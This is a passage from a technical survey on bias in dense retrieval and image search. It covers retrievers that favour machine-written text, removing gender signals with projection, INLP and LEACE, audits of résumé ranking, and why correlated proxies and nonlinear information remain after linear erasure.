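s(q, d) = log [ p(m | relevant) / p(m | irrelevant) ] + log [ p(a | m, relevant) / p(a | m, irrelevant) ]

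The second term is zero only if style has the same distribution in relevant and irrelevant passages with the same content. Suppose that 60% of the relevant passages are polished and 40% of the irrelevant ones are. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and an unpolished one loses the same amount. If a language model polishes an unpolished passage without changing its content, the passage's score rises by about 0.81.

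If this account is correct, the average difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human passages should point in a similar direction to the average difference between those of relevant and irrelevant passages. To keep topic from distorting the second direction, Huang and colleagues took the irrelevant passages from the top ten results of a keyword search for the same query. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions almost always lies between −0.11 and 0.11. The similarity between these two directions was above 0.11 in most collections and near or below 0.11 in a few.

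Length could also explain the preference, since the machine-written passages were mostly shorter than the originals. When the team replaced them with versions longer than the originals, the preference weakened but did not disappear. For the retriever DRAGON, average ΔNDSR@5 went from −0.086 to −0.039. However, a different language model wrote the longer versions, so length was not the only thing that changed.

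### A second study of training

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a less regular pattern. Xion and Nejdl measured the preferences of four retrievers that had not been trained on human relevance labels, before and after further training. They tested on SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and NQ320K, which is based on real Google queries.

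Their measure is the nDCG@1 score of human-written text minus that of machine-written text, as a percentage of the two scores' average. It ranges from −200 to 200, and negative values mean the ranking favours machine-written text.

| Retriever | SciFact, before and after MS MARCO | NQ320K, before and after MS MARCO | NQ320K, after training on its own human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117 → −38 | 51 → −17 | 44 |
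| Contriever | 20 → −26 | 18 → −23 | 96 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11 → −76 | −96 → 7 | 46 |
| AugTriever, Hybrid-All | 8 → −71 | −91 → −5 | 33 |

After training on MS MARCO, the retrievers favoured machine-written text in seven of the eight cases. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards machine-written text, but in three cases a strong preference for machine-written text weakened or became a slight preference for human text.

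Some of the values are also unreliable because the training made several retrievers much worse. The first AugTriever model put a relevant passage first for 46% of the 300 SciFact queries before this training, but for only 10% afterwards. Its score of −76 is therefore based on about 20 queries where it ranked a machine-written passage first and 9 where it ranked a human-written passage first.

Their clearest result comes from training each retriever once on human text from SciFact or NQ320K and once on a language model's version of the same text. In all eight cases, training on the machine-written version moved the retriever's preference towards machine-written text. For Contriever on NQ320K, the score went from 96 to −50. Both versions had the same content, so the difference must have come from the style of the training text.

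The two studies found opposite results for retrievers trained on Google queries. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and it favoured machine-written text in all 14 collections, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263. After training on NQ320K, all four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers clearly favoured human text. The choice of irrelevant passages may explain the difference, but Xion and Nejdl don't say where theirs came from. A difference in style between relevant and irrelevant passages is probably not the only cause of the preference. Retrievers may also favour text that resembles their training data.

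Perplexity is not a sufficient explanation either. Huang and colleagues found that passages with lower perplexity tended to get higher scores. But when Xion and Nejdl compared the human and machine-written versions of the same relevant passage, retrievers gave the higher score to the version with lower perplexity only about half the time (42% for Contriever on SciFact). Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate language model, whereas Xion and Nejdl attached a word predictor to the retriever itself, a method that may work badly once training has changed the network. Perplexity may reflect the style that retrievers learn to favour without itself affecting their scores.

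### Deleting the direction of machine writing

Relevance training seems to add a direction that machine-written text shares, and Huang and colleagues tried to delete it with the mean-difference projection described earlier. They estimated the direction from other collections, which made the test realistic because a search team will rarely have paired human-written and machine-written versions of its own documents.

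The table shows how much of the original preference remained in the five retrievers trained on relevance labels. It is based on the absolute value of ΔNDSR@5, so a new preference for human text also counts. The last column is for CDC, a correction by Haoyu Wang and colleagues (2025) that uses each document's perplexity.

| Retriever | Projection, 5 collections | Projection, all 14 collections | CDC, 5 collections |
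|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 14% | 39% | 83% |
| RetroMAE | 48% | 44% | 49% |
| coCondenser | 52% | 54% | 64% |
| TAS-B | 65% | 62% | 66% |
| DRAGON | 67% | 67% | 65% |

Letting positive and negative values cancel out matters most for ANCE. If they can, only 10% of its preference remains on the five collections and 13% on all 14. On SciFact, the projection changed ΔNDSR@5 from −0.025 to 0.095, so a slight preference for machine-written text became a stronger one for human text.

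The projection also reduced the preference for passages rewritten by a newer language model, Qwen3-32B. The preference fell in 23 of 25 combinations, with 24% to 52% of it remaining, depending on the retriever.

So much remains partly because rewriting does not move every passage's embedding in the same direction. In one collection, the cosine similarity between the change in a passage's embedding and the average change was 0.15 on average. For one passage it was −0.22, so rewriting moved that passage partly in the opposite direction. At a similarity of 0.15, the average direction accounts for about 2% of the squared length of a change. Deleting several directions might remove more of the preference, but it would also remove more of the other information in the embeddings.

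### Changing the training data instead

The other remedy is to keep the retriever from learning the preference. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of retriever on MS MARCO several times, varying only the source of the irrelevant passages. Developers normally combine passages that are relevant to other queries in the batch with "hard negatives", which are search results for the query that nobody has marked as relevant. Unlike the passages from other queries, hard negatives generally lack the polished style of the relevant passages.

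| Irrelevant passages used in training | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other queries' relevant passages | −0.024 | 0.475 |
| Hard negatives chosen from other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Standard mixture | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Ordinary hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Using only other queries' relevant passages removed about half of the preference, much as projection did. The average absolute preference was between 0.041 and 0.053 in three training runs, compared with 0.085 to 0.099 for the standard mixture. The reduction appears larger, at three quarters, when the signs are kept, because some positive and negative values then cancel out.

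Accuracy fell by 0.018 on average, but the drop varied widely. There was no drop on MS MARCO itself, while on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on debated questions, nDCG@5 fell from 0.418 to 0.350. Unlike the projection, this remedy also requires retraining the retriever and embedding the documents again.

### A direction shared with relevance

If the direction that marks machine-written text is similar to the one that marks relevance, deleting it can remove useful information. For example, a polished style is evidence of relevance in a collection where most irrelevant pages are boilerplate. If each embedding has two numbers, one for how well the words match the topic and one for polish, and the query is (1, 0.5), deleting the polish direction changes the query to (1, 0), and the ranking no longer uses that evidence.

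| Document | Embedding | Score before | Score after deleting polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written version of a good answer | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Human-written original | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Page full of keywords with no answer | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Removing polish from the embeddings makes the human-written and machine-written versions of the answer score equally, as intended, but it also moves the useless page to the top. This ranking is fairer to the human writer, but it gives the person searching a worse result.

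Huang and colleagues measured small losses in accuracy, but not for the projection in the earlier table. In the first version of their study, they estimated the direction from 1,000 pairs per collection and tested all 14 collections. On the five they highlighted, average nDCG@5 fell by between 0.001 and 0.003, depending on the retriever. The largest single loss among these five was for ANCE on MS MARCO, from 0.590 to 0.568. That projection removed less of the preference than the later one, leaving 81% in coCondenser and 90% in DRAGON on the same five collections. The team did not report how the later projection affected accuracy.

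The training experiment provides indirect evidence that style helps retrievers find answers. Choosing hard negatives from other queries' relevant passages makes the training examples difficult without introducing a difference in style. This should have restored the lost accuracy if easy examples had caused all of the loss, but nDCG@5 rose only from 0.475 to 0.478, still below the 0.493 reached with standard training. The missing style cue may explain the remaining gap, but the hard negatives came from a smaller pool and may have been less difficult than ordinary ones.

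Before deleting the direction, a search team can compare it with the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages for its own queries. If the two are clearly similar, the team should check nDCG on a collection that includes plenty of boilerplate and other low-quality pages, because a test set of clean passages could fail to show a drop in ranking quality.

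## Gender and other personal attributes

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that removing gender from embeddings did not close the gap between questions about women and questions about men. They trained 25 versions of Contriever, a retriever that learns by matching passages from the same document. The versions differed only in their random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. One version did very badly on every benchmark, so the results cover the other 24.

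### Removing gender from 24 retrievers

The team first measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the embeddings of biographies. Recording each person's gender takes one bit if the probe guesses, and fewer once it has learned from some of the biographies. Their measure, compression, is the first total divided by the second. A value of 1 means that the embeddings don't help, and 10 means that the probe needs a tenth of a bit per person. Contriever's training for search raised the compression of gender by 9% to 47% over the language models it started from, so it made gender easier to extract.

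INLP, which removes one classifier's direction after another, then cut compression to 1.4. The team repeated the searches with INLP applied to both queries and passages. nDCG@10 fell by 5 points on a scale of 100 for the gendered questions in NQ-gender, but didn't change for questions about people that don't mention gender. The scores for women and men fell by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained.

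A small example shows why removing gender information harms searches about women and men equally. Suppose each embedding has one number for the topic and one for gender. The article about a country's first female prime minister is at (1, −1), and the article about its first male one is at (1, 1). A question about the female prime minister, also at (1, −1), scores 2 with the right article and 0 with the wrong one. Without the second number, both articles score 1. The same happens with a question about the male prime minister.

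### Explaining the remaining gap

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues blame the documents or the questions, not the embeddings. Earlier research did find less informative articles about women on Wikipedia.

The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the gap doesn't depend on the linear gender signal. The retriever could still contribute to the gap in other ways. Half of its training text came from Wikipedia, and 85% of the labelled Wikipedia biographies that the team used for probing are about men. A retriever trained on such text might learn finer distinctions between the lives and careers that appear in it most often. Removing the gender direction would not correct that weakness in the embeddings. INLP also leaves nonlinear gender information in place, as the team acknowledges.

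The result is less certain than the use of 24 retrievers suggests, because they were all tested on the same few hundred questions. Using many retrievers shows that the gap doesn't depend on a lucky random seed, but another set of questions might produce a larger gap or none. The separate scores for women and men appear only in a chart, which makes it hard to compare the size of the gap with the 5-point loss.

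Comparing the retriever with keyword search on the same questions and documents would help explain the gap. Keyword search isn't trained on Wikipedia, so a similar gap would suggest that the questions or documents are the cause. A much smaller gap would make the retriever's training the more likely cause.

### Gender inside the network

Chen and colleagues looked for the parts of a retriever that cause a document's score to change when only its gendered words change. They ran five retrievers on the document pairs in Grep-BiasIR and copied internal values from the run on one document into the run on the other. If copying the values at some point in the network moves the score most of the way to the other document's score, the gender signal passes through that point.

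The signal was already in the input embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each word before any other processing. It reached the final embedding mainly through a few attention heads in the last layers, which combine information from different words. The two models that the paper describes in most detail had five such heads. These heads also responded to words that the document shared with the query, and did so more strongly when the document was relevant.

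Gender, like machine writing, may share directions with relevance in the final embedding, so erasing it could also remove information needed for ranking. Erasure doesn't always do harm, though. Using INLP to remove gender did not worsen Contriever's results on questions without gender.

Chen and colleagues also tried to change the scores by steering. They took the average difference between the network's internal values for the female and male versions of a document, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added it to the internal values as the network processed each of 100 documents. In the late attention heads, steering one way favoured the female versions and the other way favoured the male ones. At the input embeddings, steering in either direction shrank the score differences towards zero.

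That second result may not mean that steering neutralised gender. Adding the same vector to both versions of a document can't change the difference between their scores if all later processing is linear, so the shrinkage must come from the nonlinear parts of the network. One candidate is the rescaling that such networks repeatedly apply to vectors. Suppose the male version is at (1, 1) and the female version at (−1, 1), where the first number is gender and the second is content. Scaled to length 1, they differ by 1.41 in the first number. After steering by +5, they are at (6, 1) and (4, 1), and the difference after scaling is only 0.02. Steering by −5 gives the same difference. The content number also falls, from 0.71 to about 0.2, so steering has weakened the content signal along with the gender difference. Chen and colleagues say that the effect may be noise.

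Steering differs from erasure because it adds one fixed vector inside the model, whereas an eraser removes a different amount from each finished embedding. Chen and colleagues leave projection to future work.

### Clipping features in image search

Researchers have more often tested the removal of gender information in image search, usually with CLIP. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained on captioned images to give matching pairs similar embeddings. A search ranks images by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's.

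Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, proposed feature clipping, one of the earlier remedies. They estimated how much information about gender each number in CLIP's image embeddings contains, then deleted the 100 most informative numbers from both image and text embeddings. They tested the method using captions rewritten without gendered words as queries. Their bias score is the number of images of men minus the number of images of women in the first ten results, divided by the total of the two.

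Clipping reduced the average bias score on the photo collection Flickr30K from 0.359 to 0.295. Men's share of the gendered images fell from about 68% to 65%, but Recall@10 also fell, from 93.6% to 91.3%. On 1,000 test images from another collection, COCO, the bias score fell from 0.265 to 0.206 and Recall@10 from 88.0% to 86.0%. Clipping also reduced the average similarity gap between photos of men and women across 100 occupations, although the gap grew for "doctor" and "police officer".

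Deleting individual numbers relies on gender being concentrated in a few of them. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SFID, a later variant that replaces the 100 most revealing numbers with neutral averages. SFID lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying gender in face photos only from 94.7% to 94.0%. Removing five directions with INLP lowered it to 67.7%, and removing ten lowered it to 59.3%.

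Despite their difference in leakage, the two methods produced search results with similar gender skew. Zhao and colleagues searched Flickr30K with the same version of CLIP and measured how far the gender mix of the first 100 results differed from the collection's. This skew was 0.172 for unaltered embeddings, 0.074 with SFID and 0.070 with their method, which removes five INLP directions and then adds the same neutral average back to every embedding. Recall@1 stayed within one percentage point for both. The probes used face photos and the searches used everyday scenes, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, SFID removed over half of the skew while leaving gender almost perfectly predictable.

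Removing more directions for one attribute also removes information about others. Removing ten directions for age lowered the probe's accuracy for gender from 94.7% to 55.5%, which nearly erased gender too. This matters if some queries need information about gender.

### Projecting the query

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) introduced a method that needs no labelled images. The user writes prompts that mention the attribute, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and embeds them as the columns of a matrix U. The projection

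P = I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

then removes from a query everything that lies in the space spanned by those prompts. A calibrated version also uses pairs of prompts that should have the same meaning once the attribute is gone, and suppresses the directions in which they differ.

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares projection with its own method, which trains a small network to adjust the embedding of a neutral caption, such as "a person is eating salad", until it is equally similar to the female and male versions of that caption. The network learns from ordinary captions and is meant to leave explicitly gendered text unchanged.

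Their measure, MaxSkew@1000, is the logarithm of the most common group's share of the first 1,000 results divided by an equal share. If 700 of the results show men, it is log(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. For searches of FairFace, a collection of face photos, the averages were:

| Queries | Unaltered CLIP | Projection | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, such as "clever" | 0.229 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Occupations, such as "doctor" | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.145 |
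| Activities, such as "cooking" | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.077 |

Projection made the results for occupations more skewed. It did the same for race, where the skew for occupations rose from 0.574 to 0.753.

One possible reason is that projection changes only the query. The images keep their gender information, and part of it may lie along the occupation direction. Suppose that photos of men are on average 0.1 further along the "doctor" direction than photos of women, and 0.2 further along the gender direction found from the prompts. For a query at (1, −0.4), which leans slightly towards women, men's photos score higher by 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02. Projection changes the query to (1, 0), and the men's advantage grows to 0.1 because the query's lean towards women no longer partly offsets it.

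Applying LEACE to the image embeddings would avoid this problem, because the two groups in the fitting sample would then have the same average dot product with any query.

Projection also removes gender information that the user specified. Hirota and colleagues showed this with an image generator that uses CLIP's text embeddings. When the prompt specified a woman, the generator produced one every time with unaltered embeddings or with SANER, but only 58% of the time after projection. A search for "female doctor" would probably lose gender information in the same way.

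### Later tests of projection

Two studies repeated the projection test on other collections, and the results were just as mixed. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang et al., 2026) used two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and FACET, which shows people in ordinary scenes. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu et al., 2026) used captioned photos and compared the results with the collection's own mix of people rather than with equal shares.

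| Study | Images | Skew before | Skew after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.179 |
| Han and colleagues | FairFace | 0.218 | 0.161 |
| Han and colleagues | FACET | 0.478 | 0.460 |
| Lian and colleagues | Flickr30K | 0.203 | 0.141 |
| Lian and colleagues | COCO (gender and skin tone combined) | 0.134 | 0.136 |

The outcome can depend on the version of CLIP. On UTKFace, projection raised racial skew from 0.575 to 0.604 with one version and lowered it from 0.698 to 0.317 with another. A team can't assume that a result from another model or collection will hold for its own.

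Projection also reduced accuracy, with Recall@5 on Flickr30K falling from 91.0% to 84.4%. Lian and colleagues point out that the space spanned by the prompts contains more than the attribute. For example, "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor" might have the embeddings (1, −1) and (1, 1). These span both the gender direction and the "doctor" direction, so projection removes both. The difference between the embeddings is (0, 2), which contains only gender.

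Their own method removes most of the component along this difference from both image and text embeddings. It keeps a small, calculated part to limit the change to each embedding. On Flickr30K, skew fell to 0.118 and Recall@5 fell only to 90.4%. Treating only the images left skew at 0.134, and treating only the text left it at 0.133, so both contributed. This is the strongest recent result for a method that needs neither labels nor training. The method is similar to the mean-difference eraser but uses prompts instead of labelled documents.

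Han and colleagues instead decide for each query whether to intervene. If the top result is about as similar to descriptions of the attribute as to the query, their system briefly retrains the text network to favour underrepresented groups among the leading candidates. Gender skew fell to 0.051 on UTKFace and 0.053 on FACET. A query that triggers the intervention takes 467 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for unaltered CLIP.

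The method is closer to re-ranking than to erasure because it directly rewards a balanced set of results. Its decision rule intervened in over 99% of searches for people and 0.1% of searches for objects, but this was an easy test. A search engine has to make harder distinctions, such as between a query about salary negotiation and one about pregnancy.

### Searching for job candidates

Searches for job candidates have more serious consequences for individuals than most image searches. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested removing gender on FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs with equal numbers of men and women. Each CV has a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained networks to predict the biased score, as an employer with biased records would, then checked how many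 of the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores appeared in each network's top 100.

Their method was adversarial training, not a linear eraser. One part of the network predicts suitability while another tries to predict gender, and the training changes the layers they share so that the second part fails. They ran it with nine embedding models, on original biographies and on versions without names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

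| Biographies | Adversarial training | Best men found | Best women found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 93% | 40% | 54 points |
| Original | Yes | 91% | 61% | 31 points |
| Gendered words removed | No | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| Gendered words removed | Yes | 88% | 69% | 19 points |

On original biographies, adversarial training narrowed the gap between women and men for all nine models. Editing the text worked better, although a classifier could still identify gender from the edited CVs with 75% to 80% accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the edited text narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. On average, this combination found more of the best women, but the increase was larger for men. Small differences between models mean little because the top 100 contains only about 50 women and 50 men, so one candidate changes a percentage by two points.

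These networks score CVs without a search query, so the results don't show how an eraser would affect the similarity between a CV and a job description. *ConFit v2* (2025) measures gender bias in a retriever that matches résumés to jobs. Putting gender back into the training résumés, 72% of which came from men, widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%. Training with harder irrelevant examples reduced the increase to about 6%, perhaps because gender was less useful for telling those examples apart.

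*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) proposes a measure called exclusion, which is how often a résumé in the top n drops out after an edit that changes only the apparent demographic group. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) sets up a similar audit. A language model rewrites every CV in a standard format with fields such as role and skills, and the system then ranks the CVs by cosine similarity before and after the demographic change.

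The same design would suit a test of LEACE. The test would measure exclusion before and after erasure and check that qualified candidates still rank highly. It would also need edits unrelated to demographics, because any rewording can push a résumé near the cut-off out of the top n.

### Dividing a gap into its causes

The results differ largely because the gaps have different causes. The designers of FairCVdb put gender bias into the scores, so gender was useful for predicting them, and removing gender information helped. With Contriever, the gap seems to have come from something other than the linear gender signal. In image search, gender information in the images can affect the ranking even after it has been removed from the query.

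A team can estimate how much erasure could achieve by swapping the gendered words in every document and searching again. Suppose that men hold 80 of 100 places on a shortlist and make up 70% of the applicants. After the swap, the men's résumés, now worded as women's, hold 74 places. If male wording helps as much as female wording hurts, the men would hold 77 places without any effect of wording. The 30 places above an equal split then have three sources:

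| Source | Places | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered wording | 3 | 80 − 77 |
| Other differences between the résumés | 7 | 77 − 70 |
| More men in the pool | 20 | 70 − 50 |

An eraser fitted on the swapped pairs targets the first 3 places. An eraser fitted on applicants' gender labels also removes average differences in content, so it may remove some of the next 7. Removing them improves the search if they depend on hobbies or writing style, but harms it if they depend on relevant experience. Neither eraser is designed to change the 20 places that come from the pool.

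## Correlated proxies that remain after erasure

In the shortlist example, swapping the gendered words left other differences between men's and women's résumés. Most attributes are similarly correlated with other information. For example, publishers cover different subjects, and speakers of different languages live in different places. This correlated information is a proxy for the attribute, so a ranking can keep favouring one group even when the eraser has worked as designed.

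### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE gives every group the same mean embedding, so every group has the same average score for any query. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse: if every linear score has the same average in each group, the groups' mean embeddings must be equal. They call this equality of average scores statistical parity and use it as a minimal definition of fairness.

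In hiring or lending, statistical parity usually means accepting the same share of each group. Acceptance depends on a cut-off, and so does a place in the first ten search results. Groups with equal averages can still pass a cut-off at different rates.

A small difference between the group means remains in documents that were not used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared size of this difference after whitening is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting documents, so ten times as many fitting documents should make it about a tenth as large. Kiepura and colleagues fitted an eraser for 384-dimensional embeddings on about 4,200 Swiss court summaries, and a linear probe could still identify the language of the other summaries with an AUC of 0.577.

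### Equal averages, unequal top results

Suppose two groups of documents both have an average score of 0.5 for some query, and their scores are normally distributed. The standard deviation is 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B. The table shows what share of each group scores above a given cut-off.

| Cut-off | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

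The share of documents scoring above a cut-off of 0.6 is seven times as high in B as in A. At 0.7, it is about 700 times as high. If each group has 100,000 documents, about 2,275 from B and three from A score above 0.7, so the first page of results would come almost entirely from B.

LEACE applies the same transformation to every document, and its constraint doesn't make the groups' spreads equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger mention a 2024 method that matches the classes' variances as well as their means. That method would solve the problem in this example, but scores that aren't normally distributed can still have different tails.

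A wider spread of scores can be fair when it reflects relevance. A general newspaper's scores for a tax query will vary a lot because some of its articles are about tax and most aren't, and it is fair for the tax articles to rank first. But the spread can also come from noise, for instance if the retriever represents one language poorly. The documents at the top are then partly there by luck, and readers get worse results as well as fewer documents from the other group.

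Groups with equal averages can also differ in how often one outranks the other. Suppose three out of four documents in group A score 1, the fourth scores −3, and every document in group B scores 0. Both averages are 0, but a random document from A outranks a random one from B 75% of the time. A linear probe fitted to the same documents would not reveal this. He et al. point out that after LEACE, such a probe gives every document the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5, but other linear scores can still rank one group above the other. Search queries produce linear scores of this kind.

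### Information that a linear probe misses

Erased information can often be recovered. Fan and colleagues recount that early work on word embeddings removed a single "bias direction", and that Gonen and Goldberg (2019) then showed the signal was still recoverable. INLP and LEACE remove the linear signal more thoroughly, but nonlinear patterns remain.

Kiepura and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks with two hidden layers on held-out documents after LEACE had erased the true labels. Before erasure, the neural probe's AUC was at least 0.999 in every row of the table.

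| Collection | Erased attribute | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court summaries | Three publishers | 0.615 | 0.880 |
| Swiss court summaries | Three languages | 0.577 | 0.923 |
| Swiss court summaries | German and French | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| Swiss court summaries | French and Italian | 0.576 | 0.883 |
| Swiss federal laws | Three languages | 0.644 | 0.958 |

Topic can't explain the Swiss results, because every decision and law appears once in each language. The neural probe must be using traces of the language itself. The Supreme Court publishers don't all cover the same cases, so some of the remaining signal there may come from content.

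Personal attributes are just as easy to recover. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that a neural probe identified gender from biographies with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE and 99.4% before. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.5% of the time. On tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 84.5%, with chance at 50%.

Removing this information as well means losing useful information. When Saillenfest and Lemberger kept only 50 dimensions, rather than the 150 described earlier, the gender probe's accuracy fell to 54.1%, but a profession classifier also became less accurate. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes such losses as expected, because perfectly erasing one concept may remove others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear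 predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The loss may shrink as retrievers improve, since Akbari and colleagues found that their nonlinear eraser preserved more useful information in the embeddings of more capable models, which keep concepts better separated.

### When a search score can use the leftover information

A dot product can reflect nonlinear information in a document's embedding, even though it is linear in that embedding. The Cramér–Wold theorem, a standard result in probability, implies that if the embeddings of two groups have different distributions, their scores must have different distributions for at least one possible query. The practical effect depends on whether users' queries point in a direction where the score distributions differ.

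Suppose outlets A and B each divide their stories equally between tax and sport. A writes formally about tax and informally about sport, and B does the opposite. Each embedding has one number for topic (1 for tax, −1 for sport) and one for formality (1 or −1).

| Story | Embedding | Score for a formal tax query, (1, 1) | Score for a neutral tax query, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tax | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
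| A, on sport | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| B, on tax | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| B, on sport | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Both outlets have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. A neural probe can learn to multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for every story from A and −1 for every story from B. The formal query ranks A's tax stories first and gives B's tax and sport stories the same score. The neutral query treats the two outlets equally. If readers don't care about formality, the team can label and erase it as a second attribute, which solves the problem without a nonlinear eraser.

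This information is therefore less likely to affect rankings for short queries with little style than for whole documents used as queries. Even with whole documents, the harm was small in the tests by Kiepura and colleagues. Retrieval on the Swiss court summaries was nearly perfect after LEACE, despite these traces of language. They did not determine when nonlinear information affects a system's behaviour.

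The risk is greater if the search system does more than compute dot products. Some systems rank documents by Euclidean distance, and the average squared distance from a query to a group equals the squared distance to the group's mean plus the group's total variance. After LEACE the group means are the same, so a group with a total variance of 0.4 has a larger average squared distance from every query than a group with a total variance of 0.2. A neural re-ranker given the erased embeddings can learn whatever a neural probe can, and one that uses the original text bypasses the erasure.

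Even a linear component can bring back a group difference if it is trained after erasure. Belrose and colleagues used a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, and measured the gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. The refitted classifier probably gained accuracy by relying more on information correlated with gender.

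### Two outlets with different subjects

In the original two-outlet example, half of each outlet's stories were about tax. Now suppose that the outlets are the same size, but 80% of A's stories and 20% of B's are about tax. Each embedding is again (topic, outlet marker), where the topic is 1 for tax and the marker is 1 for outlet A. The query is (1, 0), a request for tax stories in neither outlet's style.

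The shares match those in the example of Texas and New York decisions, so LEACE again subtracts 0.3 from the topic value of every story from A and adds 0.3 to that of every story from B. The table compares the resulting scores with those from deleting only the outlet marker and those from SPLINCE with the topic as its protected target.

| Story | Share of its outlet | Before erasure | Marker deleted | LEACE | SPLINCE |
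|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tax | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| A, off topic | 20% | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| B, on tax | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| B, off topic | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| *Average for A* | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Average for B* | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LEACE introduced source bias into this query, which had none before because every tax story scored 1. If each outlet has 100 stories, B's 20 tax stories now rank first, followed by A's 80, so B fills the first page of ten results. When the scores were tied, a random order would have put about eight stories from A and two from B on that page. Equal average scores therefore did not produce equal exposure either.

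Deleting only the marker keeps all tax stories equal and would also remove A's advantage for a query in A's style. However, the outlet can still be predicted from the topic with 80% accuracy, so the erasure would fail a linear-probe test. LEACE passes that test, but it gives all four kinds of story different scores, so a nonlinear probe could identify the outlet every time.

Fan and colleagues warn that if content and source are correlated, erasure also changes the part of the embedding that represents content, and that this change may add bias to the similarity scores. Here the added bias is the 0.6-point advantage for B's tax stories.

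### Why equal averages conflict with equal treatment

No choice of linear eraser avoids the conflict in this example. For a fixed query, any linear transformation of these embeddings gives a score of the form

score = a × topic + b × outlet + constant

where topic is 1 for tax and outlet is 1 for A. The proof takes three steps:

1. A's average is 0.8a + b plus the constant, and B's is 0.2a plus the constant. They are equal only if b = −0.6a.
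2. Two stories on the same topic from different outlets differ by b, so equal treatment requires b = 0.
3. Both conditions hold only if a = 0, which means that the score ignores the topic.

If the outlets had the same mix of topics, the first condition would also give b = 0 and the conflict would disappear. In general, b is −a times the difference between the outlets' shares of tax stories. With shares of 55% and 45%, B's tax stories would lead A's by only 0.1.

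The same rule applies to SPLINCE. LEACE reduced the average difference between tax stories and other stories to 0.64, and SPLINCE restores it to 1 by scaling up all the scores. This also increases B's advantage among tax stories from 0.6 to 0.94 and leaves the order the same as with LEACE. Protecting the topic this way preserves the overall separation between topics, but it does not preserve equal scores for two stories on the same topic.

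He and colleagues prove the result for embeddings of any length and any distribution. If topic and outlet are correlated, and every linear score has the same average for both outlets, then a score that distinguishes topics must treat the outlets differently within at least one topic. They also show that the problem remains after perfect nonlinear erasure. Even if the whole embedding is independent of the outlet, any score that contains information about the topic must still depend on the outlet among stories with the same topic.

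Correlated proxies may help explain a result from Saillenfest and Lemberger. Their eraser brought the gender probe close to chance, but a classifier still recognised women's and men's true professions at different rates. The typical gap between those rates fell from 0.156 to 0.082. Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so even a perfect eraser would have left some gap of this kind, unless the classifier ignored profession altogether.

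The proof does not show which documents will be treated unequally. In principle, with higher-dimensional embeddings, erasure could keep all tax stories at 1 and B's other stories at 0, and equalise the averages by moving A's other stories down to −3. Readers looking for tax stories would not notice. LEACE is not designed to produce this outcome, and in the two-number example every story from an outlet moves by the same amount, including the top-ranked ones.

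### The loss of accuracy

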